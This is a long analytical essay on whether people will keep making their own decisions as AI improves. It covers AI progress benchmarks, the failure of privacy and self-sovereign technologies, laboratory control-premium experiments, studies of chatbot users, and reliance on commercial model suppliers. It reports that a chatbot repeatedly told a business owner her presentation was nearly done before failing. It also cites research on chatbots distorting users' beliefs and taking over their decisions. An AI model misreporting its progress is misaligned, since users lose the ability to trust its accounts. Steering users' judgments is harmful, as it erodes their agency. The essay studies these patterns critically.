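The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In September 2026, he saw no growth in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds newer data from OpenAI and Google and finds some growth, but OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He argues that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks, so they miss most of what makes ordinary work difficult.

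If Naam is right, people have more time than the 2028 date suggests. His evidence comes from inside AI companies, where agents should do unusually well, so slow progress there is hard to dismiss. But the evidence covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. His finding is still consistent with the rise in the share of Anthropic's research work led by agents, from under 1% to 26%, because agents can lead more of the work by completing many short tasks without getting much better at long ones.

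METR's newest results support part of Naam's argument. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

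Drago and Laine expected this difference. They wrote that AI would take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context, and that prediction has held up better than the date they forecast. The difference matters for empowerment tools because deciding what a city should value is closer to judging a philosophical argument than to fixing a program. People may stay better than AI at these decisions for longer, but a council could still delegate them to a system that makes them badly.

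AI may also reduce the time left by speeding up its own development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

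Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI still contributes to their work mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous work. If so, much of the acceleration comes from AI that amplifies its users. That same assistance can speed the arrival of agents that replace people elsewhere, so a larger share of augmentation in the usage data doesn't necessarily mean that everyone else has more time before AI displaces them.

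How soon people delegate also depends on habit. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people give agents less freedom than the agents seem able to handle, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. This delay gives empowerment tools some extra time, but a programmer can end it by turning on automatic approval for every action. A city moves more slowly because it usually adopts a budget once a year. It would adopt about two budgets in twenty-three months, so a council that spends the first year choosing and buying an advisory tool would have one budget left to try it on.

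## Why did private and self-sovereign technologies lose to convenient centralized services?

Private and self-sovereign technologies lost mainly because people had to make an effort now to avoid a harm that might never come. A self-sovereign technology lets people control their own data, identity or money instead of leaving that to a company or a state. Programmers have been building such tools since the early 1990s, and most have remained niche products. Privacy spread widely in a few cases, but only after large organizations switched it on for everyone or made it very easy to choose. This protected people without giving them much more control, which limits how far empowerment tools can follow the same path.

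### Encrypted email

PGP, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, lets people send email that only the recipient can read. Each user has a public key, which locks messages, and a private key, which unlocks them. Before a sender can write to a colleague, the colleague must have created her own pair of keys. The sender then has to find her public key, check that it is hers, and encrypt the message with it.

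Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether ordinary people could encrypt their email. They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of the time. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five team members. Four succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think the software had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted messages with their own public key, so their teammates couldn't read them. One forgot her pass phrase during the session.

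Twelve people is a small sample, and some might have worked it out with more time. But they had manuals, hints by email and an explicit request to encrypt. At home, Whitten and Tygar point out, security is a secondary goal, since people sit down to send email and hope something is protecting them. In a later test of Mailvelope, which adds PGP to webmail, nine of ten pairs failed. According to BuzzFeed News, only one of the nine exchanged public keys, and one participant said that in real life, "I would have just given up and called."

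PGP also depends on other people's effort. If half of a sender's contacts have keys, the chance that five contacts picked at random all have them is about 3%. Even if 90% have keys, the chance is only 59%.

### Personal data stores

A personal data store keeps a person's data in one place, and companies have to ask that person before they use it. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the "infomediaries" of the late 1990s, companies that would hold consumers' data and bargain on their behalf. Nearly all failed within five years. A decade later, a white paper from the start-up Mydex repeated much of what one of the failed companies, Lumeria, had written.

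Narayanan and colleagues give several reasons for these failures. Detecting fraud, filtering spam and searching all work better when one company can see everyone's data. Large services are cheaper to run per user. More control also means more decisions, and many users lack the expertise to make them safely. Consumers and businesses could also gain by bypassing infomediaries. For example, a careful driver might get a discount by giving her records directly to an insurer, and drivers who kept theirs private would then start to look reckless.

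The paper also questions whether complete control is possible. Someone who keeps her data on a home computer still has to trust its hardware and software, and she can't stop a friend from copying what she shares.

Solid, a project led by Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, is the best-known recent attempt. Each person keeps her data in a "pod" and gives apps permission to read it or add to it, so she could switch calendar apps without moving her appointments. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023) calls the adoption of personal data stores "lackluster" and notes that Solid does not support central queries across many people's data. Narayanan and colleagues had described that weakness in 2012.

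The effort of hosting a pod can't explain all of Solid's difficulties, since a company can host it for the user. Solid also needs apps that work with pods. Developers have little reason to support pods while few people have one, and developers who profit from holding users' data have a reason not to support them.

### Digital identity and Sovrin

Self-sovereign identity applies the same idea to proving who you are. Christopher Allen, an American specialist in internet security, set out ten principles for it in 2016, including that users must control their identities and have access to their own data. In *SSI 5 Years On*, Allen recalls that he was responding to Facebook's growing control over access to the online world and Google's ability to connect information about people.

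A graduate's diploma shows how it works:

1. The university signs a digital diploma with its private key.
2. The graduate stores the diploma in a wallet on her phone and shows it to an employer.
3. The employer looks up the university's public key on a shared ledger and checks the signature.

The university never learns where she applied for a job.

The Sovrin Foundation oversaw one such ledger, which volunteer organizations called stewards ran on their own computers. The foundation never found a reliable income. CoinDesk (2020) reported that it had laid off all fifteen paid employees that March after struggling to raise funds. In 2024 no new organization signed up to add records, and ID Tech Wire's *‘The Community Moved On’* (2024) reported in October that the ledger would probably close. The Sovrin Foundation (2025) blamed falling use, unclear regulation, technical problems, stewards who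 took little part in governance, and a $2 million debt from a previous board. The foundation dissolved in May 2025. According to the Sovrin Foundation (2026), the identity company Trinsic keeps the ledger as a read-only archive.

Sovrin charged organizations to write to its ledger but let anyone read it for free. The university therefore paid, although its graduates and their employers got most of the benefit. The stewards who ran its nodes also had little reason to stay. The forum post *Sovrin Announces MainNet’s ‘Likely Shutdown’* quotes Trinsic's Riley Hughes: "Without an incentive to keep operating nodes, eventually the network would break down."

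The principles of self-sovereign identity outlasted the network. In *Principles of Self-Sovereign Identity*, Allen (2026) counts more than 1,000 academic citations of the principles and describes them as the conceptual foundation of an industry, but their meaning is still disputed. In *The Myth Of Control in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022), the Dutch research institute TNO suspects some wishful thinking in the principle that users must control their identities. For instance, a graduate can decide who sees her diploma, but she can't make an employer accept it.

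### Holding your own cryptocurrency

Many people still leave their cryptocurrency with an exchange, though it should be the easiest case for self-sovereignty because holding one's own keys prevents a large and well-known harm. Whoever has the private key can spend the coins. With self-custody, the owner keeps the key, usually with a backup of 12 or 24 words on paper. With an exchange, a company keeps the keys and the customer logs in with a password she can reset. Customers of the exchanges Mt. Gox and FTX lost access to their money when those companies collapsed in 2014 and 2022.

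People who leave their coins with an exchange may be right to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner has a 2% chance each year of losing her recovery words, while an exchange has a 1% chance each year of failing and losing everything. Over ten years, she has about an 18% chance of losing her coins if she keeps them herself and about a 10% chance if the exchange does. Having control therefore helps only people who make fewer costly mistakes than the company they would otherwise trust.

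People who hold their own keys still depend on companies. In *My first impressions of web3* (Marlinspike, 2022), Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, describes making an NFT, a blockchain record that usually points to an image. When the marketplace OpenSea removed the NFT from its site, it also disappeared from his wallet. The blockchain still recorded him as the owner, but his wallet relied on OpenSea to list what he owned. A phone can't realistically run its own copy of the blockchain, so wallets get their information from a few companies' servers.

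Marlinspike concludes that people don't want to run their own servers and never will. Some people do want to, as the programmer Staltz points out in a reply to Marlinspike's essay, but a network for everyone needs far more of them.

### A test with pizza

A field experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows that a small inconvenience can change people's privacy choices. In 2014 a student project offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and economists built a study into the sign-up process. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reports that the random order in which wallets appeared affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences. More information about privacy didn't reduce this tendency.

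Stanford News' *Pizza over privacy?* (2017) describes the rest of the experiment, which covered 3,108 students and four wallets. The researchers offered one group pizza in return for three friends' email addresses, and an overwhelming majority accepted. Students who said they cared more about privacy behaved much like everyone else. About half of the students began an optional step to add encryption, but only half of those finished it.

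The pizza result is easy to overinterpret because a friend's email address is not very private, and the students may have cared more about their own data than their friends'. The wallet result is stronger evidence because it involved the students' own money and privacy, and the order of a list is a very small obstacle.

The economist Susan Athey told Stanford News that firms with better privacy policies generally don't gain customers. If so, a company has little commercial reason to offer more privacy than its rivals.

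### Where privacy won

WhatsApp brought encryption to far more people than PGP ever did. In 2016 it gave over a billion users end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. The app creates and exchanges the keys itself, but users have to trust WhatsApp to hand out the right ones, and its parent company, Meta, can still see who contacts whom. This protection is weaker than what PGP offers an expert, but much better than what most of Whitten and Tygar's participants achieved with PGP.

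HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, spread without a single company in charge. A site needs a certificate to prove that its key is genuine, and owners once had to pay for most certificates and install them by hand. In December 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public, with software that obtains and renews them automatically. Google also encouraged the switch by favouring encrypted sites in its search results from 2014 and labelling every unencrypted page "not secure" in its Chrome browser from 2018. HTTPS grew from roughly 40% of the pages loaded in Firefox at the end of 2015 to about 80% by 2020.

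Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, with refusing as easy as accepting. Before that, tracking was on unless the user found the setting that limited it. Early estimates of how many people agreed varied widely, but enough refused that Meta expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

| Success | What users had to do | Who made it happen | What users still don't control |
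|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp encryption | Install an update | WhatsApp | Meta's records of who contacts whom |
| HTTPS | Nothing | Let's Encrypt, browser makers, site owners | What websites do with their data |
| Apple's prompt | Tap one of two buttons | Apple | What Apple itself collects |

In each case a few organizations made a choice that affected hundreds of millions of people, and users had almost nothing to learn. The organizations also had their own reasons for these choices. Apple sells advertising, and France's competition authority fined it €150 million in 2025 over how it had implemented the prompt. Such organizations can also remove protection. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

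### Which causes hold up?

Effort explains PGP's failure better than it explains Solid's. WhatsApp only had to remove the effort of encrypting messages, because people already wanted to use the app. A hosted Solid pod is easy to get, but most people have no immediate use for one.

Diaspora, a social network that raised over $200,000 from the public after Facebook's privacy troubles, couldn't win on privacy alone because of network effects. As Athey says, people go where their friends are. But a product can also lose without network effects working against it. Cryptocurrency owners can hold their own keys even if none of their friends do, yet many still let an exchange hold theirs.

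In *Reflections*, Marlinspike (writing as moxie0, 2016) adds that federated services change too slowly. In a federated service such as email, many providers run compatible servers, so nobody can update them all. If one person's app doesn't support video, nobody can video call her. He argues that email still lacks end-to-end encryption, while WhatsApp added it with one update.

Marlinspike's critics dispute the need for a central service. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein replied that a single source of automatically updated software would be enough (Bernstein, 2016). *An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* accuses Marlinspike of choosing examples that suit his argument. He lists HTTP, the Web's basic protocol, as stuck in time, but few people would give up on the Web for that reason. The spread of HTTPS supports the critics, since millions of independent sites adopted encryption.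 It also partly supports Marlinspike, because browser makers could pressure sites that were slow to change, and encrypted email had no equivalent source of pressure.

Slow change also has a benefit for human agency. Marlinspike concedes that federation gives users more collective control over which changes they accept. He thinks users of centralized services have a substitute for that control, because their phone's address book lets them move to a rival app. Leaving is easier than it was, but they still have to persuade their friends to follow. Marlinspike also turned down a request to connect Signal to Matrix, a federated network, according to Matrix's reply, *On Privacy versus Freedom* (2020). *Concealing for Freedom*, a scholarly book on encrypted messaging, analyses federation as a way to withstand censorship.

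Sovrin failed for lack of revenue. Let's Encrypt doesn't charge for certificates, but it survived because it had sponsors that benefit from a safer Web.

The most general cause is that privacy takes effort or money immediately, while the benefits come later or go to someone else. The MIT results and Sovrin's pricing both fit this explanation. Many people still care about privacy, since many iPhone users refused tracking once refusing took a single tap, but they seem unwilling to spend hours protecting it.

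### New wallets and private assistants

A 2024 European Union regulation requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can hold documents such as a driving licence and reveal only what a check requires, such as that the owner is over 18. This adopts part of Allen's vision, but states provide or approve the wallets and vouch for the holder's identity.

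The law addresses two of the problems that caused Sovrin to fail. Governments have to make sure that a wallet exists, and banks, large online platforms and others will have to accept it. But citizens don't have to use it, and if logging in with Google is faster, those who have a wallet may hardly ever open it.

Private AI assistants are a test of whether privacy can succeed as part of an immediately useful product. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched Lumo in 2025. Proton promises to keep no logs and encrypts saved chats so that it can't read them. Its servers still have to process each question in readable form, so users must trust the company during that step. Marlinspike's assistant, Confer, is meant to remove the need for that trust. It runs the model in a protected part of the server's hardware designed to keep the operator out, and the user's device can check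 which software is running there.

Confer follows Marlinspike's 2022 advice to accept that people won't run servers and to use cryptography to spread trust instead. Both assistants avoid PGP's worst problems, since a person can use them even if nobody else does and doesn't have to manage keys by hand. They still have to compete with ChatGPT on the quality of their answers. Privacy also doesn't ensure that people make their own decisions, because a council member can let a confidential assistant decide her vote as easily as she could any other.

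### How far the analogy goes

An empowerment tool can help its user at once, which gives it a clear advantage over PGP. A council member who encrypts her email does more work to send the same message. If she asks an advisory system what closing the library would save, she has an answer before the vote. So the history of privacy technology is too pessimistic a guide to whether people will use AI that helps them think.

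It is a better guide to whether they will use the features that protect their agency. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to check which budgets the system left out, and one check in thirty finds something important. The member spends ten hours checking for each discovery, and most of the benefit goes to residents who never hear about it. Like encryption, the check takes effort now and protects against a harm that usually doesn't happen.

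Defaults can solve part of this problem. The system could always show the best budget that keeps the library open, even if nobody asks. But people would still have to think about that budget to judge it, whereas encryption works without their attention.

The privacy successes also left control with the organizations that made them possible. Someone who only wants to keep her messages secret may accept that. It is a more serious problem for a tool meant to preserve human influence, because whoever sets the tool's defaults can sway decisions, for example by choosing which budgets a council sees first.

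Another difference may favour empowerment tools. People seldom notice when a company copies their data, but they may notice when someone else makes a decision for them, and some may be willing to give something up to make the decision themselves.

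## Will people bear the cost of keeping their own decisions?

People will give up something to make their own decisions, but probably too little to keep them from delegating to AI that decides much better than they do. Economists measure this with the control premium, the share of expected payoff that people give up to make a decision themselves. In laboratory experiments it averages roughly 8% to 15%, and many people give up nothing. Outside the laboratory, people who hand decisions to AI often don't feel that they have lost anything. In companies, someone other than the person who was making the decisions often chooses to delegate them to AI.

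### What people pay in the laboratory

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested whether people keep authority when giving it up would earn them more. In their game, a principal can keep the right to choose a project or pass it to an agent. Both then spend effort finding out what the projects pay, and whoever has authority can overrule the other's proposal. Delegation makes the agent work harder because he can choose the project he prefers. If that project also pays the principal well, a principal who cares only about money should delegate, but many kept control. The people in control also worked harder than was profitable, while many subordinates worked too little.

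A principal might keep authority for other reasons, such as a dislike of risk or a low opinion of the agent. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to rule these out. Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before handing over the decision. At that effort, keeping the decision and delegating it are equally attractive to her. She then valued both options as plain lotteries, with the same prizes and odds but no decision attached. A principal who cared only about money would value the two lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery about 17% more, so they had given up about 14% of its value to stay in charge. They gave up more when the stakes were higher.

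In both games, keeping control also means having power over someone else. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) tested the desire for control without that power. Its 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, each took a logic quiz. In the main ten-question version, a participant first saw each of her own questions and each of her partner's for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. She could see both estimates on the screen when she chose.

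People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. If these participants had cared only about money, their beliefs about their chances would have led them to do so 56.3% of the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. About two-thirds of the excess over half was overconfidence, and the rest was a preference for control. Another 22 participants, who saw the questions instead of estimates, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. People may give up more earnings for control when they can't see how much they are giving up. In the published version, Owens and colleagues (2014) report that the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings.

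People varied widely around that average. Owens and colleagues could estimate a consistent premium for 69 participants. By the stricter of their two methods, 45 of them had a premium of zero and six paid to avoid control. The other 18 gave up an average of $3.02 per bet, about 38% of what a typical bet earned. Almost everyone bet on their partner once they thought the partner's chance of success was more than 20 percentage points higher than their own.

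Some people find making a decision a burden in itself. In *Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013), an experiment with 130 people, those who were delegated a decision by someone else tended to see it this way.

### How much better does the AI have to be?

A control premium sets a limit on how long someone will hold out. Suppose a decision pays H if a person makes it and A if an AI system does. If she will give up a share c of the AI's payoff to decide for herself, she keeps the decision as long as

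H ≥ (1 − c) × A

and delegates once

A / H > 1 / (1 − c)

With c = 15%, the right-hand side is 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, so she delegates when the AI's expected payoff is about 18% better than hers. The last column of the table shows how long that takes if the AI starts level with her and its advantage grows by 10% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Premium (c) | Whose premium it is in the quiz experiment | AI must be better by | Delay |
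|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The most common participant | Any amount | None |
| 8% | The average participant, low estimate | 9% | 0.9 years |
| 15% | The average participant, high estimate | 18% | 1.7 years |
| 38% | The 18 participants who clearly paid for control | 61% | 5 years |

If the AI's advantage grew by 50% a year instead, a person willing to give up 15% of the payoff to make their own decisions would keep making them for about five months longer. Once the AI was twice as good, they would have to give up half the payoff to keep deciding.

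The formula assumes that people think in proportions, but they may think in absolute amounts. The higher estimate in the quiz experiment corresponds to an advantage of about six percentage points. A participant with a 20% chance of answering correctly would then switch to a partner whose chance is above 26%, which is 30% better than her own. If her chance were 80%, she would switch to a partner above 86%, which is only 7.5% better. If people think this way, they would first give up the decisions they already make well.

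H and A are also the person's own estimates, which may be wrong. An overconfident council member will keep making the budget decisions longer than her premium alone would suggest, while one who overrates the software will hand them over before it decides better than she does. The limit only makes sense where people agree on what counts as a better result, and council members often don't.

### Why daily decisions may be different

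In the quiz experiment, participants answered their own questions whichever bet they chose, so betting on themselves took no extra work. Most real decisions take time. Suppose a person would give up $15 to make a choice herself rather than leave it to an AI system that would choose equally well. If choosing takes an hour that she values at $20, she delegates. This may be the most important reason to expect smaller premiums in daily life, since much of what AI offers is saved effort, and people have also given up privacy to avoid small inconveniences.

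The experiments also presented control as a clear choice between two options, which a chatbot user rarely faces. She may ask for a summary of the accounts, then for the three best budgets, then for a recommendation, and finally for a speech defending it. By the end she has handed over most of the decision, though no one ever offered her the chance to pay to keep it.

Other differences could make real premiums larger. A student with $20 at stake on a logic puzzle has little reason to care who answers it, but she might refuse to let anyone else choose her career or her child's school, however good their advice. Laboratory averages are therefore a poor guide to the decisions people consider most their own, though they are more useful for routine ones.

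A developer may also be able to satisfy people's wish for control by giving them only a little of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model that was more accurate than they were. About a third chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Allowing a smaller adjustment worked nearly as well. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes results like this to a preference for authorship, the wish to have contributed to the outcome.

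That is good news for anyone who wants people to accept accurate forecasts, but worrying for human influence. A company could let council members change any line of the budget its software proposes by 2%, and the members might feel that the budget was their own even though the software had settled almost all of it. These experiments used a simple statistical formula, so they show how little control can satisfy people, but not how people treat an assistant that argues its case in fluent prose.

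An experiment with a modern chatbot suggests that many people let AI decide for them without resisting. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 2026 paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant they were free to ignore, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. People consulted it on more than half of the problems. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance but did not eliminate the pattern.

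Surrender can still be reasonable. If the size of the two effects doesn't depend on how often the assistant errs, people gain on average as long as it is right more than three times in eight. Current models do much better than that on most such puzzles. The danger is greater where nobody can tell afterwards that the answer was wrong, as with a ten-year budget. The problems had correct answers and no personal meaning for the participants, so these results don't show that people would surrender decisions about their own lives as readily.

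### Feeling more capable

The strongest evidence that people don't experience AI use as a loss of control comes from a study by Google's Jigsaw, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covered 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded videos of notable experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Some brought a friend or relative, who could contradict their account.

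Participants most often reported that AI had strengthened their agency. They described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing emotions and dealing better with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions. One who did was a parent in Singapore who had learned enough about autism services to judge whether a clinician was worth listening to.

These gains mattered more to participants than mistakes did. An American business owner, whom the study calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she credited it with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. An American medical student who received a made-up investment figure was not bothered, because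 he had never trusted the chatbot. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weighed possible errors against how capable AI made them feel, rather than deciding whether the system was reliable.

This limits the effect of a control premium. People pay to avoid losing control when they notice the loss, but someone who feels more capable after handing over a task sees no loss to avoid. Many participants worried about the future. One American caught himself reaching for a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. But these worries did not make participants plan to use AI less.

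People whose lives were unstable tended to report the largest gains and to use AI for more sensitive matters. One American woman who had lost a parent and drifted away from friends relied on a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", while a Singaporean teacher with many friends used it mainly for lesson plans and emails. People who doubted their own judgment were more likely to defer to AI. A participant named Lila kept revising her work emails because she believed that whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than anything she could write. If this pattern holds generally, the people with the least support elsewhere may also be the quickest to hand decisions over to AI.

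Some of these gains may be real. A woman who leaves an abusive situation with AI's help has more control over her life. But Beacock and colleagues relied mainly on self-reports, and they acknowledge that greater confidence need not bring new skills or better results. The participants were also keen early adopters, and few had used AI agents. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research.

Participants' confidence rarely extended to society. Many felt unable to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. A German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it."

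### When users lose touch with their own judgment

Chat records can reveal problems that users don't report. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic.

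| Category | What could happen | Severe example | Conversations with signs that it did happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The AI's moral verdicts replace the user's own | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

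Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer but appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

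The percentages are approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since a user who later regrets a decision may never return to the chat to mention it.

These percentages also don't measure how often people delegate. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered if she ends up with false beliefs, judgments that aren't authentically hers or actions that conflict with her values. Someone who lets Claude choose her holiday and is happy with it hasn't been disempowered by this definition. A city could let Claude set its whole budget and not appear in the figures, as long as the result matched its council members' values.

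In the conversations that raised concern, users mostly asked Claude to tell them whether they were in the wrong, whether to leave a partner or exactly what to write, and they seldom pushed back when it did. Some sent romantic messages that Claude had written, followed its instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next one. A few regretted it afterwards, and some wrote "It wasn't me," which suggests that they did value writing their own messages but realized only after sending these that they hadn't.

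Users' ratings fit the same pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own. They stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. Ratings therefore reveal harm only once users have noticed it, after they have already acted.

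This matters for training because developers use human preferences to decide which answers to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not reduce such replies or substantially increase them. Such training may do little to correct the problem, but the test does not show that it makes it worse.

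To look for a trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within high-risk topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles with an AI. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it is not yet good evidence that people defer to AI more than they used to.

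### Whose decision is it to delegate?

Workers want to hand some of their work to AI and keep the rest. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). The workers favoured automating about 46% of the tasks they rated, most often to free time for more valuable work. In about 45% of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

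The survey measured what workers wanted, not how much pay they would give up for it. Suppose the worker who costs her firm $80,000 a year would take a 15% pay cut to keep her decisions, lowering her cost to $68,000. With an assistant that raises her output by 20%, the amount she used to produce in a year would cost the firm about $56,700, before paying for the software. With the agent that does 60% of her work and $10,000 of supervision, the same output would cost $42,000. To match that with the assistant, she would have to take a 37% pay cut. Few people in the quiz experiment gave up that share of a $20 bet, and a salary is a much larger sum.

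Most workers won't get to make such an offer, because a manager decides what to automate. A manager can value control highly and still delegate everyone else's decisions. Suppose she runs a purchasing department and replaces the judgment of its 20 buyers with an agent that follows her rules. The buyers lose their decisions, while she keeps hers and may gain some, because the agent carries out instructions that an experienced buyer would have questioned. Her wish for control then speeds up delegation. The experiments on authority can't rule this out, because their principals chose whether to give up their own authority, not other people's.

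Competition also makes control more expensive for a firm than for a person. Someone who gives up 15% of a payoff to make her own choice is a little poorer. A firm with $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs would turn a $10 million profit into a $5 million loss if it gave up 15% of its revenue to keep people making its decisions. It could afford the $1.5 million needed to do this for a tenth of the business, but even that may become too much if its rivals delegate decisions to AI and lower their prices. Shareholders may also replace a chief executive who accepts lower profits, though an owner is free to accept them.

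A city council can't lose customers to a competitor, so it can keep control of its decisions longer than most firms can. Disagreement among its members may also help it keep control. In experiments, teams in conflict place a very high value on decision rights, while teams that reach decisions smoothly value them much less than individuals do, often close to zero. If councils behave the same way, the nine members will fight to keep the vote on the library and let software decide the items they never argue about, which may account for most of the money.

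## What happens when empowerment tools run on models their users do not control?

A council that keeps its vote can still lose control of the AI tool it uses to inform that vote. Most AI products send users' questions to a commercial model, and the company that owns the model can change the answers, raise the price or end the service. Users lose little if they notice the change and can switch to an equally good model within days. Otherwise, they remain subject to the owner's decisions.

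### What an owner can change

Suppose the city's advisory system runs on one supplier's model. The supplier can affect the system in seven ways.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the council |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The supplier ends the service a week before the budget vote | Members lose the tool when they need it most |
| Price | Each question costs three times as much | Members test fewer budgets |
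| Terms | New rules forbid some uses by public bodies | The supplier decides what the council may use the tool for |
| Version | A new model replaces the one the city tested | Forecasts change although the accounts haven't |
| Refusals | A filter blocks questions about the security of the water system | Members vote on that spending without the tool's help |
| Default opinions | The model treats low debt as more important than services | Members lean towards a priority they didn't choose |
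| Logging | The supplier keeps every question for 30 days | Members risk exposing their plans, or ask less candid questions |

Members notice at once if they lose access or have to pay more, but a new model version or a shift in the model's default opinions may show up only as a different ranking of the same budgets. The supplier then has the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, even if nobody at the company wanted it.

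Model owners routinely replace old versions. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would leave its API, the connection through which outside software uses its models, on 11 December 2026. Versions that customers have fine-tuned stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). With the recommended replacement for the inexpensive GPT-5 mini, customers pay four times the old price per input token and 2.5 times the old price per output token. A tool that uses a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a year would cost $1,500 a year to run instead of $450. A smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $150, so switching could save money if Luna does the job well enough.

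From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for the retired Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, so customers' software keeps working but its answers may change, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) points out. A council that had checked the old model's forecasts against real results would have to repeat those checks on the new model.

A product can also get worse without changing its name. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, accused Anthropic in *The Pulse* of silently weakening Claude Code and banning corporate accounts without warning. In April 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the problems with Claude Code had specific technical causes, which it had documented and fixed. This explanation answers the charge of bad faith, but customers still had to work out for themselves whether the tool or their own work was causing the problems.

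### Suppliers that are also competitors

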